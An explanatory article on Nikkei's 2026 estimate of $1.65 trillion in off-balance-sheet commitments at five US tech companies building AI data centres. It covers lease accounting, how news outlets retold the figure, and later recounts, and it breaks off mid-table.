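# The reaction to Nikkei's $1.65 trillion "hidden debt" finding and the debate over AI borrowing in 2026

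## What Nikkei reported, and the accounting a reader needs

Nikkei's "hidden debt" finding is an estimate of what five American technology companies have promised to pay under contracts not yet on their balance sheets. The companies are Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. People in the industry call them hyperscalers because they run very large cloud data centres. Since 2025, they have been building and renting data centres for artificial intelligence faster than their own cash comfortably allows. Kohei Yamada (2026), in *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn*, put the promises at $1.65 trillion, more than the $1.35 trillion he counted on the companies' balance sheets. Nikkei Asia, the English-language outlet of the Japanese newspaper publisher Nikkei, ran the article on 21 July 2026.

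The figure went viral within days, and critics replied that the money was neither hidden nor debt. Much of the dispute is about accounting, and it is easier to follow after seeing why such rich companies wanted outside money.

### From cash to borrowing

Until 2024, the big US technology firms were among the lightest borrowers in the investment-grade market (the market for bonds that rating agencies think unlikely to default), according to *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* (2026), by Christian Eufinger and Yuki Sakasai of the business school IESE. Their cash from operations comfortably covered both capital expenditure (capex, the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers) and payouts to shareholders. The rating agency Moody's calls this the "asset-light" model, in a passage quoted in *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can’t last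 forever* (Ma, 2026). Software and intellectual property brought in the money, and neither needed much construction or electricity.

At the start of 2025, forecasters expected the hyperscalers to spend $296 billion on capex in 2026. By mid-May 2026 they expected more than $690 billion. Eufinger and Sakasai estimate that this would take almost all of the group's operating cash flow, leaving almost no free cash flow, which is the cash from operations that remains after capex. The companies differ widely, however. Oracle's projected capex was about twice its operating cash flow, and Amazon's also exceeded its cash flow. Alphabet and Meta were projected to have a little cash left after capex, and only Microsoft a meaningful amount.

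So the companies turned to the bond market, where their sales rose from $20 billion in 2024 to $109 billion in 2025, by Eufinger and Sakasai's count. About $90 billion of the 2025 total came in the last four months of the year. Other counts differ a little; Gerut (2026) gives $121 billion for 2025 in *Google, Meta and the AI ‘hyperscalers’ are on a $1 trillion borrowing*.

Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $10.9 billion to $46.5 billion during 2025, but Gerut notes that the company still had $126.8 billion in cash at the end of that year, so a shortage of cash does not fully explain the borrowing. Companies also borrow partly because data centre programmes run for years. Most of the new bonds fall due more than five years out, which locks in funding for the whole build, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution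 that central banks own. Gerut also points to competition, arguing that each company follows its rivals into larger investments because it expects to lose less by overbuilding than by falling behind.

Instead of issuing bonds to build a data centre, a technology company can rent one from another company that borrows the money, buys the land and puts up the building. According to Egemen Eren's *Building AI on credit* (2026), a rising share of AI capex comes from long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements. Renting commits the technology company to many smaller payments over time instead of a very large one at the start, and it changes what the company has to record in its accounts and when.

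### A bakery's accounts

Marlow Bread is an invented bakery. Its balance sheet lists what it owns and what it owes on a single day. It owns $50,000 in cash and $150,000 worth of ovens and fittings, so its assets total $200,000. Its liabilities are the sums it owes because of something that has already happened. It owes $15,000 for flour that the miller has delivered, $5,000 in tax on profits it has earned, and $60,000 that it has borrowed, for a total of $80,000. The remaining $120,000 is the owners' share, or equity.

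Only the $60,000 counts as borrowings. Marlow raised it by selling a bond, which is a loan that investors can sell to one another. The bakery pays the investors 5% interest, or $3,000, each year and repays the $60,000 after ten years. The liability went onto the balance sheet on the first day because that was when the cash arrived.

Marlow now decides to open a second shop. It signs a ten-year lease on a building that the landlord has not finished, with rent of $24,000 a year, or $240,000 in all. In the same week, the bakery orders a $40,000 oven for delivery next spring. It has now promised to pay $280,000, three and a half times its total liabilities, but its balance sheet has not changed.

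This is because the landlord has not yet handed over the shop and the manufacturer has not yet delivered the oven. *No, Big Tech Isn't Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt* (Kam Leung, 2026) explains that under US accounting rules a tenant generally records a lease when it commences, meaning when the tenant can use the property, and not when the two sides sign. (Leung's firm, Finterm, sells financial software.) Similarly, a buyer of goods comes to owe the money as the supplier delivers them. Until then, Marlow reports both contracts, if they are large enough to matter, in the notes to the accounts, the explanatory pages that follow the balance sheet in the same financial statements. The shop is an uncommenced lease and the oven is a purchase commitment, and both are off-balance-sheet commitments.

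When the shop opens, Marlow has to put the lease on its balance sheet, but not at $240,000. Money due in ten years is worth less than money due tomorrow, so the bakery discounts each payment. At 5% a year, with the rent due at the end of each year, the sum is

24,000/1.05 + 24,000/1.05² + … + 24,000/1.05¹⁰ ≈ $185,000.

Marlow records a liability of that size and an equal asset, its right to use the shop. Suppose the oven arrives on the same day and Marlow pays cash for it.

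| | Before signing | After signing | Shop open, oven paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $200,000 | $200,000 | $385,000 |
| Total liabilities | $80,000 | $80,000 | $265,000 |
| of which borrowings | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Equity | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Commitments in the notes | none | $280,000 | none |

The lease more than tripled the bakery's total liabilities. The oven added nothing, because Marlow paid cash for it. Borrowings are the same in all three columns, and would have risen only if the bakery had taken out a loan to pay for the oven. Nikkei's $1.65 trillion corresponds to the bottom row of the middle column.

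### The article of 21 July 2026

Nikkei published the finding first in Japanese. 이데일리's *장부에선 안 보인다"…빅테크 AI 투자 '숨은 빚' 2460조원* (2026), a Korean news report of 20 July, already cites the Nihon Keizai Shimbun, Nikkei's Japanese daily, as its source. The English version followed a day later. All five companies except Oracle were about to start reporting second-quarter results, and Yamada warned that the figures might rise again when they did.

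Nikkei went through the companies' recent financial statements and "other materials" and added up what the balance sheets left out. Yamada names two kinds of contract, for chips and servers that suppliers have not yet delivered and for data centres that are not yet running. For the most recent quarter the total came to $1.65 trillion, against "roughly $1.35 trillion in debt" on the balance sheets, or about $1.22 outside the balance sheet for every dollar on it. These figures are not exact, since Nikkei says "the data includes some estimates."

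Leung read the whole article, checked the company filings, and found that the smaller figure, $1.35 trillion, equals the five companies' total liabilities, although it is called "debt." In the bakery example, it corresponds to the $80,000, not the $60,000.

Yamada also reported that the off-balance-sheet total had grown eightfold in four years. MacroBusiness' *AI CDO anyone?* (2026) quotes the same opening sentence with "roughly four years", which is the better wording. An eightfold rise to $1.65 trillion implies a starting point of about $206 billion, and Leung got almost exactly that by adding up the same categories for fiscal 2022. But the companies' fiscal years end at different times. Oracle's fiscal 2022 ended in May 2022, four years before its latest figure. Fiscal 2022 ended in December for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, so if Nikkei used the same base, their part of the growth took little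 more than three years.

Nikkei singled out Meta and Oracle. Meta had about $420 billion in off-balance-sheet commitments, which Yamada called nearly triple its recorded debt; Tom's Hardware's *AI tech companies have ‘hidden debt’ worth around $1.65 trillion, report claims* gives the recorded figure as $140 billion. Oracle had $273.3 billion at the end of May, more than 30 times its level four years earlier. Yamada linked the jump to Stargate, Oracle's data centre project with OpenAI, for which Oracle leases buildings from outside operators. Together Meta and Oracle accounted for about 42% of the $1.65 trillion, although Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft are all bigger businesses. Two long summaries from 23 July, the Thai bangkokbiznews' *เจาะลึก ‘หนี้แฝง’ 5 บิ๊กเทคเดิมพัน AI* (2026) and the Chinese 金融界's *AI热潮推高谷歌、微软等美国五大科技巨头隐性债务，总规模达1.65万亿美元* (2026), match the English text on all of these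 amounts.

The article is milder than its headline. Yamada wrote that companies disclose these obligations in annotations to their quarterly statements and that this is "a legitimate practice under accounting rules". He objected that it "may make it difficult for retail investors to recognize risks", meaning people who invest their own savings and seldom read the notes. In his opening sentence he went further and said the commitments were making it harder for investors in general to judge the risk. His evidence better supports the narrower claim, because he cited an investor report by the bank Morgan Stanley and a February report by Moody's, and the analysts behind both had plainly read the notes. Moody's had counted $662 billion in leases that had not yet begun at the five companies at the end of 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

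Nikkei also warned that many of the commitments will reach the balance sheet once the data centres open, as Marlow's lease did. According to 金融界's account of the article, if demand for AI has fallen short by then, the centres will stand partly idle, their value will drop and their users will take losses. Demand is hard to predict because Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and the technology giants invest in companies that then spend the money on the investors' own chips and cloud services. Nikkei also cited BIS economists on "shadow borrowing", their name for raising money from institutional investors without adding to the debt on one's own books.

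A company can rent a data centre and still carry much of the risk. Nikkei's example, repeated by bangkokbiznews, is Meta's campus in Louisiana. Meta leases the space and owns 20% of the venture that runs the site, with funds of the investment firm Blue Owl Capital as its partner. Meta has also promised to cover investors' losses if it gives up the lease.

All five companies declined to comment on the "hidden debt", bangkokbiznews reports. The article covers their side only briefly. It cites $1.45 trillion in orders that customers of Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon had already placed, and quotes Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, as saying its investments were "not speculative".

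Nikkei repeated the count on 4 November 2026 and got about $3.2 trillion, nearly twice the level of six months before. *미국 빅테크 5곳 '장부 밖 부채' 6개월 새 2배로* (유, 2026), a report for the Korean edition of HuffPost, puts Meta's commitments at about $810 billion, up 90% since the end of March, which fits the $420 billion in the July article. Alphabet's had risen about 160% to $1.05 trillion, the most of the five, but Nikkei cautioned that Alphabet seemed to have changed part of its method of calculation, which makes the two dates hard to compare. The totals are hard to compare for the same reason, because Alphabet's increase of roughly $650 billion is about two-fifths of the whole rise since July's count, and an unknown part of it may come from a change in method.

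## How news outlets retold the finding in July and August 2026

Nikkei Asia charges readers for its articles, so many people probably learned of the $1.65 trillion figure secondhand. Leung paid $18 for the original and said so, to show that the fact-check was not based on a screenshot or a summary from social media.

A short summary of the article could easily leave out its qualifications. Yamada contrasted "hidden debt" with "actual debt" in the first sentence and called the total an estimate. His other qualifications, on legality, disclosure and retail investors, came further down. The retellings differ in which of these points they kept and what they added from elsewhere.

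### 21 July: Semafor and The Next Web

Chivers (2026), in *Concerns grow over AI giants’ hidden debts*, summarised the finding for the news site Semafor at 7:10 a.m. New York time on 21 July. According to the item's introductory line, the five companies "have accumulated $1.65 trillion in debt from the data center buildout". The line omits the word "hidden" and gives no other sign that the sum differs from ordinary borrowing. Chivers mentioned the finding alongside a rebound in technology shares, which had slumped on fears of an AI bubble. Semafor published the item more than two hours before the New York stock market opened, so the rebound was not Wall Street's response to Nikkei's English article.

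The Next Web published a much harsher version the same day, titled *Five tech giants are hiding $1.65tn in AI debt*. Nikkei wrote in its headline that the debts "soar", while The Next Web accused the companies of hiding them "using the trick that toppled Enron". Enron was an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after concealing debts from its investors.

Much of the Enron material seems to come from a different article, Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech AI Spree Revives Accounting Devices That Toppled Enron* (Iacone, 2026). It covers the special purpose vehicles (SPVs) that technology companies create to finance AI projects. An SPV is a separate legal entity that owns an asset and borrows against it. The Next Web quoted an analyst's remarks to Bloomberg Law and then applied the SPV description to Nikkei's whole total, writing that the money "is tied up in off-balance-sheet vehicles".

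Nikkei had counted undelivered orders and uncommenced leases, and neither requires a separate entity. Marlow Bread needed none for its shop or its oven.

The Next Web explained how the system works using Meta's Louisiana data centre, Hyperion, which involves a separate entity. It reported that this entity took on $27 billion in debt, less than 2% of the $1.65 trillion. By mid-July, Meta expected total investment in the project to pass $50 billion, according to bangkokbiznews, which would be about 3% of Nikkei's total. The Next Web also cited figures from outside Nikkei's count, including $119 billion of purchase obligations at Nvidia, which is not one of the five companies.

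Yamada had warned that the next quarterly reports might push the total up. The Next Web turned this into a warning that investors would see "less than half the leverage" in those reports. The fraction comes from dividing $1.35 trillion by the sum of Nikkei's two figures, which gives 45%. But leverage usually means a company's borrowings relative to its equity or earnings, which Nikkei's figures do not measure.

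The Next Web kept two of the main caveats, calling the arrangements "perfectly legal" and telling readers that the disclosures were in the footnotes. It also quoted the analyst Gil Luria, whose comment fits poorly under that headline: "Enron's crime wasn't having special purpose vehicles. Enron's crime was hiding them."

### 22 July: Tom's Hardware and TechSpot

Tom's Hardware was more careful. Its headline puts "hidden debt" in quotation marks and attributes the number with "report claims". The article explains that the practice is accepted, and it includes the $1.45 trillion of customer orders and Matt Garman's defence of Amazon's spending, both of which The Next Web left out.

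Some details still changed in the retelling. Oracle's "more than 30-fold" increase became a 2,900% jump, which means exactly 30 times the earlier figure. Tom's Hardware also described the contracts as signed but not yet in force, although a signed lease already binds the tenant.

According to Tom's Hardware, Nikkei itself had cited Enron, and a Chinese retelling makes this likely. *不透明融资增加，美五大科技巨头“隐性债务”达1.65万亿美元* (倪, 2026), a Global Times article, mentions Enron directly after a comment from an executive at a Japanese audit firm. The same comment appears in bangkokbiznews, which names Nikkei as its only source. The Global Times sentence about Enron adds that its case was different in essence from that of the technology companies. If that qualification came from Nikkei, The Next Web left it out when it used the comparison in its headline.

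Tom's Hardware added its own caveat that the companies were not committing fraud. Its article described Meta as "owing $420 billion in unlisted debts" but conceded at the end that the obligations are "technically not debt", though "they still behave like one".

In the comments, one reader, apparently responding to the Enron passage, asked how the practice could still be acceptable after Enron and WorldCom, which both collapsed in accounting scandals. Another, who signed as a retired accountant, replied that nothing goes on the balance sheet until one side has carried out part of the contract.

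TechSpot's *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, and other US tech giants are hiding $1.65 trillion* (2026) uses the verb "hide", as The Next Web did. Just below the headline, TechSpot called the debt "legal and technically disclosed", but the article's second sentence refers to "that undisclosed sum". TechSpot did note, as many other outlets did not, that the difficulty is mainly for retail investors.

TechSpot also credited Nikkei with an estimate of "roughly $3 trillion in total debt". This is the sum of $1.65 trillion and $1.35 trillion, which Yamada had compared but not added. Adding Marlow's $80,000 of liabilities to its $280,000 of commitments in the same way would give $360,000 of "total debt" for a bakery that had borrowed $60,000.

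TechSpot made smaller mistakes too. It attributed the study to "Japanese market analysts", although Nikkei is a newspaper publisher, and compared Meta's $420 billion with a financial statement for fiscal 2026, which would not end until December.

TechSpot's example of Hyperion, the Louisiana campus, had already appeared in Nikkei, but outlets described the $27 billion figure attached to it differently. Accounts that follow Nikkei closely give it as the cost of the project, The Next Web as the debt of the separate entity, and TechSpot as an investment by Blue Owl Capital. TechSpot itself added that the rating agency S&P had recently cut Oracle's long-term rating from BBB to BBB-, one notch above the "junk" grades given to bonds with a higher risk of default.

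TechSpot's changes then appeared in *AI丨美國五大科企AI隱形債務 被曝達1.65萬億美元*, an item from the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞). It also mentions the Japanese market analysts, calls the sum "undisclosed", and includes the $3 trillion total and the fiscal 2026 statement. None of these details are in Yamada's own sentences on the same points, so the item's writer almost certainly worked from TechSpot or a copy of it. The item still names Nikkei as the source of the $3 trillion figure.

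### Closer retellings

Several outlets made fewer changes. On 23 July, the Chinese technology site IT之家 repeated Nikkei's statement that some of its data were estimates, which all the English rewrites above left out. Tom's Hardware and TechSpot called the total estimated, but that explains less about how Nikkei calculated it.

The Global Times article is also close to Nikkei's, but adds an interview with Wan Zhe, a professor at Beijing Normal University. She said the obligations would turn into debt on the balance sheet rather than vanish. If AI earns money on schedule, she argued, the companies' cash flow will cover the payments. If it does not, the payments will fall due while data centres are losing value, and together these could wipe out profits for a time. She also thought ordinary institutions, as well as individuals, would struggle to see the risk, which goes further than Yamada's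 remark about retail investors.

Trade journalists tended to use drier words. Telecompaper's *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants* has "hidden" in the headline, but its summary uses the phrases "off-balance-sheet liabilities" and "long-term commitments for AI infrastructure". The Australian site MacroBusiness reproduced Nikkei's opening lines almost unaltered under the headline "AI CDO anyone?", although those lines don't discuss collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). These are bundles of loans that a bank sells to investors in slices, and they played a large part in the 2008 financial crisis.

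In India, The Wire's *The Trillion Dollar Blind Spot in Big Tech's AI Boom* took unusual care over the word "hidden", explaining that the obligations are "not even hidden, in the sense of being concealed", because the companies disclose them. But it took little care over "debt" and told readers that the five companies "owe more money off the books than they do on them", which treats the whole $1.65 trillion as money already owed.

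### From TechRadar to Business Today

TechRadar published the version furthest from Nikkei's text a week later, on 29 July. *Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Oracle 'are hiding an estimated $1.65 trillion'* begins with the claim that the companies are "concealing huge debts outside their official financial statements". The commitments are not on the balance sheets, but the companies disclose them in the notes, which are part of the financial statements. TechRadar never mentioned the notes, so a reader of its article alone would conclude that the companies had not disclosed the commitments at all.

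TechRadar, like The Next Web, attributed the debts to special purpose vehicles and quoted Tom Selling, an accounting consultant who had spoken to Bloomberg. He asked what would happen if one of the companies "was a house of cards" and this accounting was holding it up. TechRadar noted that the structure is legal "when applied correctly" and ended by saying it was unclear whether the companies resembled Enron at all. It also wrote more than other outlets had about the companies that were also selling new shares, which reduces existing shareholders' stakes.

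Fortune followed on 31 July with an article mostly about bonds, in which Ma argued that investors would not absorb the companies' borrowing forever. His account of Nikkei's finding is among the more careful ones. He wrote of "so-called hidden debt", called the practices legitimate, and said that the obligations were "not totally hidden" because companies often disclose them in the notes. The headline is less careful and calls the $1.65 trillion "hidden borrowing", although commitments such as chip orders for next year are not borrowing.

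Ma also cited a second estimate, from Moody's, which had put the off-balance-sheet deals at $1.2 trillion, more than $820 billion of it for data centres still under construction. Moody's saw no imminent risk to the companies' investment-grade ratings. Citing S&P Global, Ma reported that the hyperscalers were paying bond investors a higher premium than before. S&P attributed the increase to the flood of new bonds and rising leverage, and Ma did not link it to Nikkei's finding.

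By then the $1.65 trillion figure was out of date, but it continued to circulate. Yamada had warned that it might rise, and Alphabet's next filing alone had lifted Leung's version of the total to $2.14 trillion.

The finding reached the Indian magazine Business Today on 9 August. In the headline of *Nearly $500 billion in debt issued in 2026* (2026), the magazine asks whether big tech is borrowing too much. The $500 billion is new debt that companies had sold during the year, separate from the commitments in Nikkei's total.

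Business Today says the five companies "could have" $1.65 trillion in liabilities outside their "public balance sheets", against $1.35 trillion "officially disclosed". The wording is very close to TechRadar's, which also includes "an investigation by Nikkei Asia", "liabilities", "public balance sheets" and "officially disclosed", and this suggests that the writer drew on TechRadar as well as, or instead of, Nikkei. "Liabilities" is a better word than Nikkei's "debt" for the $1.35 trillion, if Leung is right about what that number contains. "Officially disclosed" is worse, because it implies that the companies had not disclosed the rest.

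| Outlet | Headline wording | Word for the obligations | Caveats kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamada, 21 July | "hidden debts soar" | "hidden debt", "future debt" | Legal, disclosed, partly estimated |
| Chivers, 21 July | "Concerns grow" | Debt | None in the introductory line |
| The Next Web, 21 July | "are hiding" | Debt | Legal, disclosed |
| Tom's Hardware, 22 July | "report claims" | "hidden debt", "technically not debt" | Legal, disclosed, estimated |
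| TechSpot, 22 July | "are hiding" | Debt | Legal, disclosed (but also "undisclosed"), estimated |
| TechRadar, 29 July | "are hiding an estimated" | Debts, liabilities | Legal, estimated |
| Ma, 31 July | "hidden borrowing has exploded" | "so-called hidden debt" | Legal, mostly disclosed |
| Business Today, 9 August | "borrowing too much" | Liabilities | "could have" in the summary |

News outlets repeated the caveat about legality more than any other, perhaps because it made the story more striking. The phrase "perfectly legal" can reassure readers or suggest that the law is too weak, and The Next Web placed it right beside the comparison with Enron.

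### Two different figures of $3 trillion

In late August the number in the headlines nearly doubled. On 22 August, the financial site 24/7 Wall St. published *Alphabet, Meta, and Microsoft Are Hiding $3 Trillion in Debt* (Duprey, 2026). Five days later, Axios covered a new Morgan Stanley analysis in *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). The bank had counted roughly $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments to AI infrastructure at seven companies, including Nvidia.

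Morgan Stanley's $3 trillion differs from the $3 trillion that TechSpot published in July. TechSpot's figure combines the obligations on and off the balance sheets of five companies. Morgan Stanley's covers seven companies and excludes the debt and lease obligations on their balance sheets, which the bank put at a further $770 billion. Axios called Morgan Stanley's figure "commitments", but Duprey's headline did not.

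Morgan Stanley's $770 billion figure is a useful check on Nikkei's comparison because it covers two more companies than Nikkei's $1.35 trillion but is far smaller. This is probably because Morgan Stanley counted only debt and leases, while Nikkei's figure, as Leung reads it, includes all liabilities.

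## What the $1.65 trillion consists of

Nikkei did not publish its calculation. Leung rebuilt it from the five companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and reached $1.6507 trillion. Leases that had not yet started account for $821.4 billion of that, and purchase and construction commitments for $829.2 billion.

Leung pulled the data with Finterm's own software, so the fact-check is partly an advertisement for it. But company filings are free to read, and Meta's and Alphabet's confirm the amounts for those two companies, which together make up half of the total.

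### How Leung rebuilt the figure

The leases are mostly for data centres, while the purchase commitments include servers, electricity, construction work, cloud capacity from other providers, parts for products and licences for content. Leung counted only what the companies had contracted to pay, not investments they had merely said they hoped to make. But buyers can leave some of the contracts by paying a fee, and some payments depend on the supplier reaching a milestone.

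The total is 8.0015 times Leung's $206.3 billion for fiscal 2022, which fits Nikkei's eightfold rise and means growth of about 68% a year over four years. A match with the $1.65 trillion alone could be chance, since anything from $1.645 trillion to $1.655 trillion would round to it, but matching the growth as well strongly suggests that Leung added up the same things as Nikkei. The Moody's estimate that Ma cited separately supports the lease half, because it included more than $820 billion for data centres still under construction.

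### Company by company

Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its first-quarter report, lists $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet begun and $237.67 billion of non-cancelable contracts as of 31 March 2026. The total is $420.55 billion, which matches Nikkei's "about $420 billion".

On the same date, Alphabet had $75.6 billion of uncommenced leases and $332.4 billion of purchase commitments and other contractual obligations, for a total of $408.0 billion (Alphabet, 2026). Nikkei singled out Meta and Oracle, but Alphabet's total was only about $13 billion less than Meta's.

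The amounts for the other three companies are based on Leung and Nikkei. Leung reports $196.6 billion of leases and $142.1 billion of purchases for Microsoft, and Yamada reports $273.3 billion for Oracle. If Leung used the same figure for Oracle, about $210 billion remains for Amazon.

| Company | Uncommenced leases ($bn) | Purchase commitments ($bn) | Total ($bn) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 182.9 | 237.7 | 420.6 | Company filing |
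| Alphabet | 75.6 | 332.4 | 408.0 | Company filing |
| Microsoft | 196.6 | 142.1 | 338.7 | Leung |
| Oracle and Amazon | 366.3 | 117.0 | 483.4 (about 273 and 210) | Yamada for Oracle's total, the rest by subtraction |
| All five | 821.4 | 829.2 | 1,650.7 | Leung |

The mix varies widely between companies. Leases are less than a fifth of Alphabet's commitments, but about three-quarters of Oracle's and Amazon's combined. The mix matters because the leases will become liabilities, as Marlow Bread's did, while purchases that a company pays for on delivery will not.

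Commitments of similar size can also burden companies very differently. Meta (2026) reported first-quarter revenue of $56.3 billion, about half of Alphabet's, although the two companies' commitments were almost the same size. *Oracle, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) gives Oracle's revenue for the year to 31 May as $67.4 billion, so its commitments were about four times its annual revenue.

### Where the $1.35 trillion comes from

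Of the $1.35 trillion in total liabilities that Nikkei called debt, only $430.0 billion is borrowings, by Leung's count.

The remaining $920 billion consists of ordinary business obligations. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the second quarter, lists total liabilities of $281.5 billion on 30 June, of which $98.2 billion was long-term debt. Alphabet also owed $20.3 billion to suppliers and $15.1 billion in pay and benefits. It had set aside $17.4 billion for fines and settlements, mainly fines from the European Commission, and $22.8 billion for taxes it expects to pay in later years. Another $7.2 billion was deferred revenue, money customers have paid for services Alphabet has yet to provide, which it will normally settle by providing those services rather than by paying cash.

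Meta's accounts provide an independent check on Leung's reading. Nikkei's "nearly triple" ratio is based on about $140 billion of recorded debt. Meta (2026) reported long-term debt of $83.66 billion at the end of June. It had issued $24.9 billion of that during the quarter, Fortune (2026) reported, so its long-term debt at the end of March was roughly $59 billion. The $140 billion is far too large to be borrowings alone, so it must include other liabilities.

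If "debt" means borrowings, Meta's commitments were about seven times its debt, not three, and the ratio for all five companies rises from 1.2 to 3.8. Nikkei's loose wording therefore made its comparison less dramatic. These ratios don't measure how indebted the companies are, because they compare payments that stretch over decades with what the companies owe today.

Morgan Stanley's $770 billion of recorded debt and leases is compatible with Leung's $430 billion. It is higher because it includes leases already on the balance sheets and covers two more companies, Nvidia and the chipmaker Broadcom. It is also more recent, and Alphabet and Meta alone added more than $40 billion of long-term debt in the second quarter. In November, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said he expected the debt of the seven largest AI firms to pass $800 billion by the end of the year, according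 to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Nikkei had published a figure of $1.35 trillion before. In October 2025 it reported that the world's 1,300 largest technology companies had about that much interest-bearing debt, according to Notebookcheck's *Debt of major tech companies hits $1.35 trillion*. That figure, from the data provider QUICK FactSet, did cover loans, bonds and similar borrowing. It is evidence against the idea that the five companies had borrowed $1.35 trillion, though a reader might mistake it for confirmation, because those five would have to owe as much by mid-2026 as all 1,300 had owed nine months earlier. The matching numbers are probably a coincidence, since the later one is explained by Leung's sum of the five companies' liabilities.

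### Weak points in the sum

The $1.65 trillion is a plain sum of future payments, with no discount for time. For long leases this makes a large difference. In July, Meta signed about $68 billion of further data centre leases with terms of 18 to 20 years, according to BTW Media. Suppose that Meta pays this in equal amounts over 19 years, or about $3.58 billion a year. At 5%, the rate in the bakery example, the liability on opening day would be

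3.58/1.05 + 3.58/1.05² + … + 3.58/1.05¹⁹ ≈ $43 billion.

This is 64% of the undiscounted amount. A rate of 5% is realistic for a strong borrower, since Alphabet sold dollar bonds early in 2026 at an average interest rate of 4.8%. If all $821.4 billion of leases shrank in the same proportion, they would add about $520 billion to the companies' liabilities. The actual effect depends on the length of each lease. Meta's leases run from just over one year to 30 years, and at 5% a 30-year lease shrinks to about half its undiscounted amount.

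Discounting matters less for purchases, because the companies will pay for many of them soon. Alphabet's $332.4 billion included $138.0 billion in short-term commitments, and Meta expected to pay about $90 billion of its $237.67 billion by the end of 2027. Some of Meta's leases, however, will not begin until 2036, and a 30-year lease starting then would run until 2066. In the total, a dollar due to a server maker this year counts the same as a dollar of rent due in the 2060s.

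The Microsoft figures also come from different dates. Leung's lease figure is from March 2026, but the purchase figure is from June 2025, more than a year before Nikkei's article. According to *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026), an article on an investment site about AI infrastructure, Microsoft's quarterly report for September 2026 doesn't give a total for purchase commitments either. Commitments elsewhere were growing quickly, so the old figure was probably too low. But even if Microsoft's purchase commitments had doubled since then, the five-company total would have risen by less than 9%. Nikkei's data "includes some estimates", and Microsoft's purchase commitments may be one of them.

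The companies also define purchase commitments differently. Amazon leaves out everyday orders that it can generally cancel, and Meta counts only contracts that it cannot cancel. Alphabet's wider total includes open purchase orders, which it has placed but not yet received. Sean concludes that the three companies' figures should not be added together, but that is stricter than a rough total requires. By his arithmetic, the part of Alphabet's figure that was mostly open orders was $122.3 billion in September, or about 13% of its purchase commitments.

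Some of the money also has little to do with AI. Meta's contracts include parts and products for Reality Labs, its consumer hardware division, and Alphabet's include content licences. Neither company says how much these cost, but both say most of the money is for computing infrastructure and related supplies.

Nikkei's total doesn't include some commitments. At the end of March, Alphabet had promised to cover up to $37.4 billion in payments if other companies default, for instance on the rent for a data centre. Meta might have to buy up to $14.72 billion of additional cloud capacity if the provider can't sell it to someone else. In April, Meta also signed infrastructure contracts worth about $24 billion, too late for its March figures. Together these commitments come to about $76 billion, or less than 5% of Nikkei's total.

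### Past $3 trillion

Leung's total rose by $488 billion to $2.14 trillion after Leung updated Alphabet's figures in the reconstruction and left the other four companies' unchanged. On 30 June, Alphabet had $85.2 billion of uncommenced leases and $811.0 billion of purchase commitments and other obligations, up from a combined $408.0 billion at the end of March.

Almost all of the increase, about $479 billion, came from purchases. Most of Alphabet's commitments were long-term supply agreements that reserve future production of data-centre equipment and product components. Alphabet expected to fulfil them mostly by 2030. The largest single jump in "hidden debt" during 2026 therefore came from orders to suppliers, although many of the July articles had used a leased data centre in Louisiana as their example.

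Meta's second-quarter report raised the total again. Its leases that had not yet started had grown to $278.99 billion and its other commitments to $349.31 billion, according to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*. Updating Leung's sum with these figures as well brings it to about $2.35 trillion, with no new figures for Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle. This excludes the $68 billion of leases that Meta signed in July.

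Axios splits Morgan Stanley's August count of roughly $3 trillion into $1.1 trillion of leases that have not yet started at the five hyperscalers and $1.7 trillion of purchases at all seven companies. These add up to $2.8 trillion, and Axios does not explain the difference, which may be due to rounding or a smaller category.

The bank put Alphabet's purchases at $707 billion, not $811 billion. Both numbers are in Alphabet's report for the same quarter. The smaller one covers only contracts with more than a year left to run, and the larger one also includes open purchase orders. An analyst's choice between them changes the total by $104 billion.

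In its November financial stability report, the Federal Reserve counted more than $1 trillion of uncommenced leases at the same seven companies, and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees, according to Lichtenberg. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for a minimum quantity even if it does not use it. A residual value guarantee is a promise to make up the difference if an asset is later worth less than an agreed amount. Barr called the sum the "potential maximum nominal value" of the obligations. The companies could owe less, because they pay on a guarantee only if the asset's value falls short. The Fed also noted that the amounts were undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt, much as Leung had argued in July.

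By 30 September, the commitments of Alphabet, Meta and Amazon had grown again. The table below shows Sean's figures from the companies' filings, with the wider definition of purchases used for Alphabet.

| Company | Spring 2026, total ($bn) | 30 September, leases ($bn) | 30 September, purchases ($bn) | 30 September, total ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 408.0 | 130.5 | 924.4 | 1,054.9 |
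| Meta | 420.6 | 355.7 | 454.5 | 810.3 |
| Amazon | about 210 | 164.9 | 254.4 | 419.3 |

The totals for Alphabet and Meta match the $1.05 trillion and $810 billion in Nikkei's November article, so Nikkei probably still counted the same categories. Its new total of about $3.2 trillion leaves roughly $900 billion for Microsoft and Oracle.

Nikkei had warned that Alphabet seemed to have changed part of its method. The filings suggest that the change affected contracts with variable prices or quantities. In March and June, Alphabet counted these only at their minimum. In September it used the maximum that the contracts allowed, according to Sean. Alphabet's purchase commitments rose by $113 billion between June and September, so unless its other commitments shrank at the same time, the new method can account for at most about 7% of the increase in Nikkei's total since July. Alphabet had already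 added $488 billion under the old method.

The rival totals differ in the companies they cover, the obligations they include and the date:

| Count | Companies | What it includes | Date of the figures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, reported by Fortune | Five hyperscalers | Uncommenced leases | End of 2025 | $662bn |
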